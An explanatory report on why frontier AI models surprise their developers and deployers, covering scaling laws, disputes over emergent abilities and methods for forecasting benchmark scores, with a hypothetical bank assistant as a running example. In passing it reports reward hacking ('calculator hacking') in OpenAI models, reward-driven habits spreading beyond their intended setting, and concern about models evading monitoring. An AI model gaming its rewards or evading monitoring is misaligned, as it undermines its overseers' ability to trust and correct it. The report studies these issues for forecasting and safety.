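# The unpredictability of new frontier AI models and what it means for deploying them in public-facing systems

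## What can surprise in a new frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable when it is released. Such models write text and computer code, answer questions, interpret images and, with the right software around them, carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many more organisations rent them and build them into their own services, such as an airline's booking assistant or a bank's chat window. New versions appear every few months and usually do better than their predecessors on standard tests, but they may also do things that neither the company that trained them nor the organisations that rent them foresaw.

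Frontier models are unpredictable partly because of how developers make them. Programmers of conventional software specify what the software should do. In deep learning, the method behind all frontier models, they specify only the procedure that uses data to adjust a very large set of numbers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that nobody enters facts or skills by hand, and that developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training.

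### From the training run to the chat window

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text or code and predicts the next token, the unit of text it works with, often a word or part of one. Wherever the prediction is off, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. The training loss is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

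Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training shapes how it answers and acts. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. They alternate training with testing until the results meet their specifications. After an internal review, they decide whether to release the model and to whom.

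A model is one part of a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Other systems add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model. It may offer a system of its own, and it may also sell access through a programming interface so that another organisation, the deployer, can run the model inside a service it designs. A public-facing system is a service that gives members of the public the model's output under an organisation's name. Once it is running, the developer and deployer can gather feedback from real conversations, known as production traffic, and make corrections.

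The EU's AI Act defines these roles somewhat differently, in definitions reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A "provider" is anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A "downstream provider" builds a system around a model, whoever made the model. A bank that designs its own assistant on a rented model seems to be both a deployer and a downstream provider.

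Suppose such a bank has run its assistant for a year. Customers type questions into a chat window, and the rented model writes replies that appear under the bank's logo. In the system prompt, a page of instructions that precedes every conversation, the bank's staff have told the model to answer questions about accounts, cards and loans, to give no investment advice, and to pass complaints to a human. The assistant handles 50,000 conversations a day. The developer then releases a successor model, and the bank switches to it over a weekend without changing the system prompt.

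### Three kinds of surprise

On Monday a customer pastes the code of a web shop into the bank's assistant and asks why payments fail. The old model would have given a vague answer, but the new one finds the bug and two security holes, and writes working code to exploit the holes. Nobody at the bank had tested for this, because the old model could not do it and a bank's assistant has no use for it. This is an unexpected capability. A capability is what a model can do when a user asks and helps it do its best.

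A similar case on a larger scale came in the spring of 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained its model Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks; the model gained its security skills from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic then gave the preview only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). This does not mean the skill surprised everyone at Anthropic, since a model that gets better at writing code may well get better at breaking it. But a developer evidently cannot tell what skills a model will have from the list of what it was trained to do. In this case, Anthropic recognised the danger before a general release, so the public did not have to discover it.

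Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI model how to fix her mortgage rate and adds that the central bank has lost its mind. The old model would answer the question and ignore the remark, but the new one agrees with her at length. The old model could have written the same reply, so the upgrade has changed a propensity rather than a capability. A propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use, and one that shows up as an opinion or a value judgement is an expressed view. Whether the model holds the view in any deeper sense matters little to the bank, because the text appears under its name. Regulators also distinguish propensities from capabilities. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists offensive cyber skills under capabilities, and discriminatory bias and unreliable performance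 under propensities.

The best-documented real case of an unexpected propensity is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin". After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that the word had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". During reinforcement learning, the reward meant to encourage that playful style had scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. Developers applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI suspects a loop in which some rewarded answers contained these words, the model used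 them more often, and its answers were then used in later training. By the time staff found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and they had to add an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to suppress the words.

Mentioning goblins is harmless, but the mechanism behind it is less reassuring because it isn't specific to goblins. Rewarding a manner of speaking in one setting changed how the model spoke in others, and the first launch went ahead before anyone at OpenAI had clearly seen the pattern.

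A new model can also surprise its deployer by making a known error more often. The bank already knows that its assistant occasionally quotes a fee that does not exist. The old model did this in one conversation in 10,000, or five times a day, and a clerk could write five apologies. If the new model does it in one conversation in 500, the bank would have to write a hundred apologies a day.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often 20 known kinds of misbehaviour would occur in OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their largest error for that model was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward in a way its developers did not intend. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of their other errors were far smaller.

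Calculator hacking was an unexpected propensity when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1, and only later became a known fault. So the categories depend as much on what people know at the time as on the model. They still matter for testing, because testers cannot count a fault they have not yet identified. Williams and colleagues therefore run an open-ended audit of a new model's answers to find unidentified kinds of misbehaviour, and also count instances of each known kind.

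### An early statement of the problem

In February 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT appeared, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic) described what it called a paradox. A model's loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and model size, following a scaling law that holds over several orders of magnitude. But what the model will be able to do, what users will ask of it and what it will answer do not follow any such curve. The paper's contribution was to bring these points together, which it did not claim were new individually, and to examine what happens when companies act on the predictable part.

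Their best-known example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) got under 1% of the sums right, while a model with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any single day. Similarly, the loss is an average over a great many tasks, so it is easier to predict than performance on any one of them. Researchers have since disputed how sudden such "emergent" abilities are.

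Users can enter anything into a language model, so the bank may not discover an ability until someone happens to ask for it. The video game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic they liked. To show that harmful abilities can also go unnoticed, the researchers had language models predict whether criminal defendants would re-offend, a task the models were not built for and, the researchers stressed, should not be used for. The largest model was 63% accurate, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's false-alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS, although the model's rates were lower than those of COMPAS for both groups.

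A model's outputs are also open-ended, even when the input is fixed. When asked to say something offensive, one research team's AI assistant instead listed offences by other AI systems, with made-up details.

Ganguli and colleagues argued that predictable loss speeds up the development of models whose consequences developers cannot anticipate. Because lower loss goes with better performance on average, a company can work out what a better model will cost and expect a return on it, but it has no similar way to predict which uses will go wrong.

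The models in these experiments were small by present standards, and three-digit addition stopped being a challenge long ago, but the central claim has held up better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects further transformative abilities as the loss on OpenAI's main evaluation data falls from about 0.76 to about 0.7. He does not know what they will be and says the company may not be testing for them today.

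### Chance in one model and doubt about the next

People often call language models unpredictable for a simpler reason, namely that the same question can get two different answers. A model does not compute a single reply. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion. Bengio and colleagues count inconsistent outputs for identical inputs among the weaknesses of current systems. For a deployer this is a nuisance, but a measurable one. Let p be the probability that the bank's present assistant quotes a false fee when a customer asks about fees. The bank can put such questions to it n times and count. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the resulting estimate is

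√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a p of 1%, that comes to about 0.3 percentage points after 1,000 trials and 0.03 after 100,000. The bank can make it as small as it likes by running more trials.

The successor model has a probability of its own, q, and no number of answers from the present model will reveal it. Before the successor exists, a forecaster can only spread bets over possible values of q. The variance of the error rate that the bank will eventually observe over m conversations then has two parts:

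Var(observed rate) = E[q(1 − q)]/m + Var(q).

The left-hand term is the variance from chance in individual answers, and it shrinks as conversations accumulate. Var(q) is uncertainty about which model will arrive, and it does not depend on m, so more conversations do not reduce it. If the forecaster thinks q is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, then over 100,000 conversations chance contributes a standard deviation of about 0.03 percentage points, and uncertainty about the model contributes 0.8. Sampling the old model cannot reduce the uncertainty about the new one, which is nearly all of the total.

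Even full knowledge of the training recipe might not remove this unpredictability. Ganguli and colleagues cite reinforcement learning research on Atari games in which changing only the random starting numbers produced markedly different results from run to run. Those were small game-playing programs, so the finding does not carry over directly to frontier models, but it is a reason not to assume that knowing a model's recipe is enough to predict its behavior.

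Prediction becomes easier once the developer has trained the successor, because it can then sample the new model before releasing it. Williams and colleagues could forecast rates only because they did this. But repeated sampling gives a precise answer only for the conditions under which the sampling takes place. The researchers attribute their forecasting error on calculator hacking mainly to differences between the simulated setting and the live service, including the tools available to the model. A larger sample from the same simulation would have made the forecast more precise without correcting that error.

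## Why training loss is easier to forecast than ability

A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run wants to know beforehand what it will get. For the training loss, it can find out fairly cheaply. When researchers train language models of different sizes by the same recipe, the loss falls along a regular curve as computing power grows, and small models are enough to find the curve. A common formula for this scaling law is

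L(C) = E + aC^(−b).

L is the finished model's loss on text that was not in its training data. C is the computing power used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 operations. E is a floor, the loss that would remain with any amount of computing power. Nobody can be sure what name a programmer will give the next variable, so even a perfect model would make some errors in predicting code. The last term, aC^(−b), is the part of the loss that computing power can remove. The constant a sets its size, and b sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

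In practice, the removable loss shrinks slowly. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues estimated b at about 0.05, using a version of the formula without a floor. At that value, doubling the computing power reduces the removable loss by only about 3%.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

The developer can work out E, a and b from small runs before the large one. Suppose it trains three models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, and measures losses of 1.2000, 1.0766 and 0.9786 (invented figures). The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.1234 and the second by 0.0980, which is 79.4% as much. Under the formula, every tenfold increase removes the same share of the loss above the floor, so each further reduction should be 79.4% of the one before. All the reductions, including the first two, add up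 to 0.1234/(1 − 0.794), or about 0.60, which puts the floor at 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.60. A model with 10,000 times the computing power of the largest of the three should then reach a loss of about 0.75.

Small measurement errors grow when the curve is extended to a larger model. If the loss of the largest small model had been 0.002 higher, the same calculation would have given a floor of 0.64 and a forecast of 0.77, so the error in the forecast would be about eight times the error in the measurement. It is safer to train more than three small models and fit the curve to all of them. The recipe also has to stay the same, because a different mix of data or a different design can give a different curve. The forecast therefore gives the loss only for one recipe at one level of computing power, and someone still has to decide to pay for that training run.

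### What OpenAI could foresee about GPT-4

The best-known public demonstration of forecasting loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. It fitted a scaling law, which included a minimum loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and it was highly accurate.

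OpenAI then tried to forecast an ability: how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval, which a model passes by writing code that works. Staff based the forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate for each group. Most of the forecasts were close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But the logarithm of a pass rate is much like a loss, and the method only works if small models solve each problem at least once in many attempts. It can't forecast success on problems that small models never solve, where a new ability would be most surprising.

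The report also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was "hindsight neglect", a task in which someone takes a bet with good odds and loses, or takes a bad one and wins, and the model must judge whether the bet was sensible. Among earlier models, the larger ones had done worse on this task. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

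### OpenAI's loss from GPT-3.5 onwards

Developers rarely publish their models' losses, but in November 2026 Pachocki did so for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures are for log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for every token in the test text. A token given a probability of 50% contributes 0.69 to the average, and one given 5% contributes 3.0.

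Log-perplexity can also be converted back into a probability. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to an average (strictly, a geometric mean) probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, for the token that actually came next. The table adds this conversion to Pachocki's figures.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Converse fluently |
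| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Make good use of written-out reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Begin to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki chose OpenAI's internal codebase as the test text because the company relies on it most to measure its progress in pretraining. He warns that it is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

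A model that could hold a conversation and one that produced new mathematics differ by ten percentage points of average probability. No one could infer mathematical ability from the number 47%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, says more bluntly than Pachocki that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which points on this scale. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, so it was looking for this ability and noticed when the results came. It does not yet know which abilities to test for between 0.68 and 0.70.

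Even training loss was not easy to forecast by extending its trend over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend in 2025 would have expected the mathematical model around 2030.

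This does not refute the scaling law, because the law relates loss to computing power and not to dates. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues for a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the combined gains from two years of ordinary research and a larger computer. The published chart does not show how much each factor contributed. Raschka would still like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would also make it possible to check a scaling law.

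### Disputes about the measure

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would cross a limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. PYMNTS reports that he did not specify the first limit or a date.

Pachocki also lists perplexity's weaknesses. Developers use different test texts and train on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also does not capture advances outside pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps and becomes much more capable without any change in its perplexity. And nobody knows the floor, the E in the formula. As a model approaches it, Pachocki expects progress in perplexity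 to look slower while smaller improvements bring larger leaps in ability. If he is right, a flattening curve would not be a reason for deployers to be less cautious.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports the objection, thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. A small test set drawn from one company's code could make a model look better than it is if its training data contained a lot of similar code.

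Mowshowitz also reports a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a file into 300 tokens and a model predicts them with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 270. If another tokenizer cuts the same file into 270 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 1.00. An uncorrected change could make the graph look flatter after GPT-4 than it should, although it would not explain the drop in 2026 if the later models share a tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests reporting loss per byte of text instead. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base, which had a loss of 0.819, directly with OpenAI's models only because MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer and Microsoft had access to the test set.

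Lower perplexity does not always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, if a model predicts one sequence confidently and correctly, there must be another sequence on which its perplexity is very low but its prediction is wrong. Choosing between models by perplexity can also favour the less accurate one. For example, two models might be tested on two questions, each with two possible answers. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 45% both times, so it prefers the wrong answer both times, and its average loss is 0.80. The second gives the right answer a probability of 90% on one question and 10% on the other, so it gets one right, but its average loss is 1.20 and selection by loss would reject it.

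Figures from Anthropic count against using loss as a guide to ability. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his comparison of losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before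 o3, the stronger model.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including indices of ability after post-training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. He warns that a limit on pretraining alone might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which faulty rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores.

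Kaplan's comparison weakens the case for using loss as a single measure of the frontier, but it doesn't show whether loss tracks ability when post-training stays the same. Mowshowitz sees the correlation and asks how much of it arises because everything improves over time. Thirteen models released in sequence by one company are not enough to answer that question.

### The dispute over emergence

A related dispute began before OpenAI published its graph. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. Typically, models score no better than chance across a wide range of sizes, then well above chance once they are large enough. One test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 had failed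 it, and its developers had suggested that the model's design might be the cause. PaLM, a larger Google model of the same general design, then scored above chance. On this view, nobody could have predicted PaLM's success by extrapolating from smaller models, because their scores were flat.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jump in ability may come from how tests are scored. Many tests give credit only if every token of an answer is right, so a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero, the same as one that writes nonsense. The researchers looked at abilities that others had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match with the right answer,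 and the other only when the model rated the right option highest. They then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the changes needed to correct each answer, and found steady improvement instead of a jump. Using more questions, they also found that small models were sometimes right where a shorter test had recorded zero. They produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks too, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

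This is good evidence that gradual improvement underlies many sudden jumps. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that loss on some of their tasks improved while accuracy stayed flat. But all-or-nothing scoring often reflects what users need, because they usually want the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number, for example, doesn't reach the right person. Hindsight neglect is also harder to explain by the choice of scoring rule, since scores on that task fell before they rose.

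### Twenty steps in a row

Long tasks show how both sides can be right. Suppose the bank lets its assistant act on accounts, and a customer asks it to move all her direct debits and standing orders to a new joint account. The job takes 20 steps, and a mistake in any step makes the whole job fail. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the job with probability p^20.

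| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 1% |
| 0.90 | about 12% |
| 0.95 | about 36% |
| 0.99 | about 82% |

If successive models get 90%, 95% and 99% of individual steps right, their progress looks ordinary. But on a job that requires 20 correct steps in a row, the first model nearly always fails and the last mostly succeeds. Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 81% adds about 0.3 percentage points to the completion rate, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 15.

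The bank would be surprised even if it knew all this. To predict the next model's completion rate, it would need to know that model's accuracy per step before the model exists, and know it very precisely, because 0.98 means 67% of jobs completed and 0.99 means 82%. Tests on weak models give little warning. At 0.70 per step, a model completes fewer than one job in a thousand, so a test of 100 jobs would most likely find no successes, and the testers might record that the model cannot do the job.

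The bank would also have to know which ability to measure. Finding a security hole in a web shop and writing code to exploit it also takes many steps, and models' accuracy on each step may have risen smoothly over several generations. But nobody at the bank had a reason to measure that accuracy. Researchers usually find the smooth curve afterwards, when they know which ability to look for.

Customers use the assistant more as it improves. When it completes 12% of these jobs, perhaps 20 customers a day try it, about 18 of their jobs fail, and a clerk does them instead. When it completes 82%, more customers hear about it and 500 a day rely on it. About 90 jobs a day then fail at the bank, five times as many as before, even though the model is much better.

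Real tasks don't follow the formula p^20 exactly, because a model may notice and repair a mistake, one error may make the next more likely, and some steps are far harder than others. The formula illustrates how a smooth change can look abrupt, but it isn't suitable for forecasting a particular product's performance.

### From loss to a multiple-choice score

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) show that, at least for multiple-choice tests, all-or-nothing scoring is only part of the problem, and replacing it with gentler scores isn't enough to restore predictability. Schaeffer was also the lead author of the 2023 paper, so the result is partly a correction by one of the same researchers.

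The researchers used five families of language models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), with between 70 million and 13 billion parameters, and twelve well-known multiple-choice benchmarks. They included versions saved partway through training to get many levels of computing power within a family. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' scores correlated with computing power. A correlation near 1 means that more computing power reliably goes with a better score on that question, and one near 0 means that computing power is almost useless for predicting the score. They then repeated this measurement at each stage of the calculation that turns a loss into a test result.

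The calculation starts with the log probability of the correct answer among everything that the model could write next. This is the training loss with its sign reversed, but for one question instead of a whole body of text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this log probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of questions in every model family they examined.

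Taking the exponential turns the log probability into an ordinary probability. This keeps the models in the same order, so rank correlations do not change.

The damage begins when the test restricts the model to the answers on offer. The researchers discarded everything else that the model might have written and rescaled the probabilities of the available choices so that they sum to 1:

p(correct, among the choices) = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong choices)].

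After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75.

Accuracy then converts the result to 1 if the correct choice has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, which weakens the correlation further. The researchers also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct choice, 0 for each wrong one). This weakened the correlation little further, but it did not recover what was lost by considering only the answer choices. The Brier score had made some apparent jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, so a score can improve smoothly and still be hard to predict from computing power.

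The pattern also appeared beyond ARC-Challenge. Across the benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the results, the predicted order of the scores held in at least 82.4% of cases under each of three measures of correlation.

Test scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. These appear in the denominator of the formula, and a scaling law for the correct answer gives no information about them. Suppose a small model gives the correct choice a probability of 4% and the three wrong ones 2%, 1% and 1%, with the rest spread over other text. It answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct choice 10% but one of the wrong ones 12%, so it answers incorrectly, even though its loss on the correct answer, which scaling laws track, has fallen from 3.2 to 2.3.

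Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong choices tend to rise together as computing power grows. A plausible reason is that a better model learns what an answer to such a question looks like, and wrong options look like answers too. But for a given probability of the correct choice, the probability of the wrong ones can differ by many orders of magnitude. These differences don't average out over many questions the way random errors in a sum do. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another may or may not change the result, depending on whether either was close in probability to the right one.

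The researchers think that fitting a separate trend to every wrong choice in every question might solve the problem, but they do not know whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately, given the spread. They also cite work in which averages over dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends than single tasks did. Those averages would be more useful to a developer that wants an overall score than to a bank that cares about one job.

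The models in this study were far smaller than frontier models, and many had no post-training to turn them into assistants. The experiment also covers only multiple choice, the simplest case of the problem. When a bank's customer asks about a fee, there is no fixed list of options, so the right figure competes with last year's fee, the fee for a different account and every other amount that would look natural in the sentence. Pretraining can lower the loss on the right figure by making it more probable, while making last year's fee more probable still.

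## Forecasting the next model's test scores

Training loss is a poor guide to a model's score on any one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, so several research groups have tried to forecast scores in other ways. Some of their methods need only the amount of computing power that a developer plans to use. Others need a partly trained model, or a finished one that has not yet been tested on a harder benchmark.

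### Before training

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built a forecasting method on this. It starts from the published scores of many existing models and compresses each model's scores into a few numbers, which stand for its underlying abilities. It then fits a curve that relates those abilities to the score on a harder test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the curve is logistic, which in its simplest form means

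score = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·s + c))).

Here, s is the list of a model's abilities, and the forecaster fits w and c for each test. The curve is nearly flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. Suppose three successive models score 1%, 2.7% and 7%. All three look like failures, but three more gains in ability of the same size would raise the score to 17%, 36% and then 60%.

Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves only to weaker models. These curves predicted the scores of stronger models more accurately than curves based on computing power or parameter count. The researchers also preregistered predictions and later compared them with the scores of newly released models. But to use this method, a forecaster needs the new model's scores on the easier tests or has to guess its abilities from its planned size.

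A developer that has only a budget can use *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the highest score that a given amount of pretraining can realistically lead to. The researchers took about 5,000 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from public leaderboards and tested about 2,400 more themselves. For each model, they recorded the computing power used to pretrain its base model and its scores after post-training. The six benchmarks included IFEval (following instructions), MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (professional and academic knowledge).

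To allow for differences in post-training, the researchers again fitted a curve that rises and levels off, to estimate the score that 98% of models at a given level of computing power do not exceed. A model ten points above the curve counts about 46 times as much in the fit as one ten points below, so the curve ends up near the top of the data.

The researchers did not use the single best score, because one odd model can set it. For example, a model whose name begins with "Benchmaxx", built on Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B, scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, while the next best model on the same base scored 36%. The researchers note that such spikes can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked answers, but they did not investigate this one.

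Training a model with 10^24 operations would take about 12 times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter example in the previous section. For that amount of compute, the curves give attainable scores of 83% on IFEval, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

To check whether the curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and counted how many models from the next period scored below them. They did this for three pairs of periods, ending in March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores computing power. Only 2% of models should score above the curves, so a two-point error can mean that 4% do, twice as many as intended. The measure also doesn't show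 how far above the curves those models score.

Mathematics was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable MATH Level 5 score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end, while the attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. Nobody could have forecast the rise in mathematics from model size alone. The researchers acknowledge that a new kind of training recipe could raise the limit on other tasks too.

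The time test also covered only levels of computing power that already appeared in the earlier data, so it shows how well the curves work for newer models but not for larger ones, which matter most to a frontier developer. Outsiders also often lack the inputs needed to forecast a frontier model's scores. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public record, found only seven systems that appear in both the table of resources and the table of capabilities.

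### During training

Developers can test a model before its training ends, but early versions fail hard tests almost completely, so their scores hardly differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. A model that could never have found the step "divide both sides by 3" itself may still rank "divide" among its five most likely next tokens, and may do so more often as training continues.

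The researchers used ten such measures, including the rank of the expert's token and how widely the model spread its probabilities. They combined each with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare ones more weight. This produced 80 proxy metrics, all computed from a single pass through the solution. The experts in these experiments were other language models, though they could also be people. The researchers kept solutions with wrong answers.

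The forecasting test used OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers published many versions saved during training. For each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers chose a proxy using only the early versions, up to 80,000 training steps, and fitted a curve relating the proxy to accuracy. They then predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computing power.

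The proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it was off by 0.3 points while both alternatives were off by more than 9. But on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it was off by 6.9 points while the forecast from computing power was almost exact. The proxy's main advantage was that it avoided the other methods' largest errors, which reached 13 points.

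The 18-fold range lies within one model's training run, so the experiment does not show that researchers can use a small model to predict a larger one's performance. Patel and colleagues did not use the method to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning tests, and they did not try it on open-ended writing or tasks that involve tools.

Proxy metrics also helped to rank different models. The researchers compared 18 models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult reasoning benchmarks. A combination of proxies, tuned on four benchmarks and tested on the other two, had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. Such a ranking could help a developer choose between candidate models, but it does not predict their scores.

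Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, makes a bolder claim about predicting when an ability will appear. The paper studies induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" occurs again, a model with this ability predicts "B". Before a model can do this, part of its network learns to look back at the previous token, and Howe used the formation of this part as an early sign that induction would follow.

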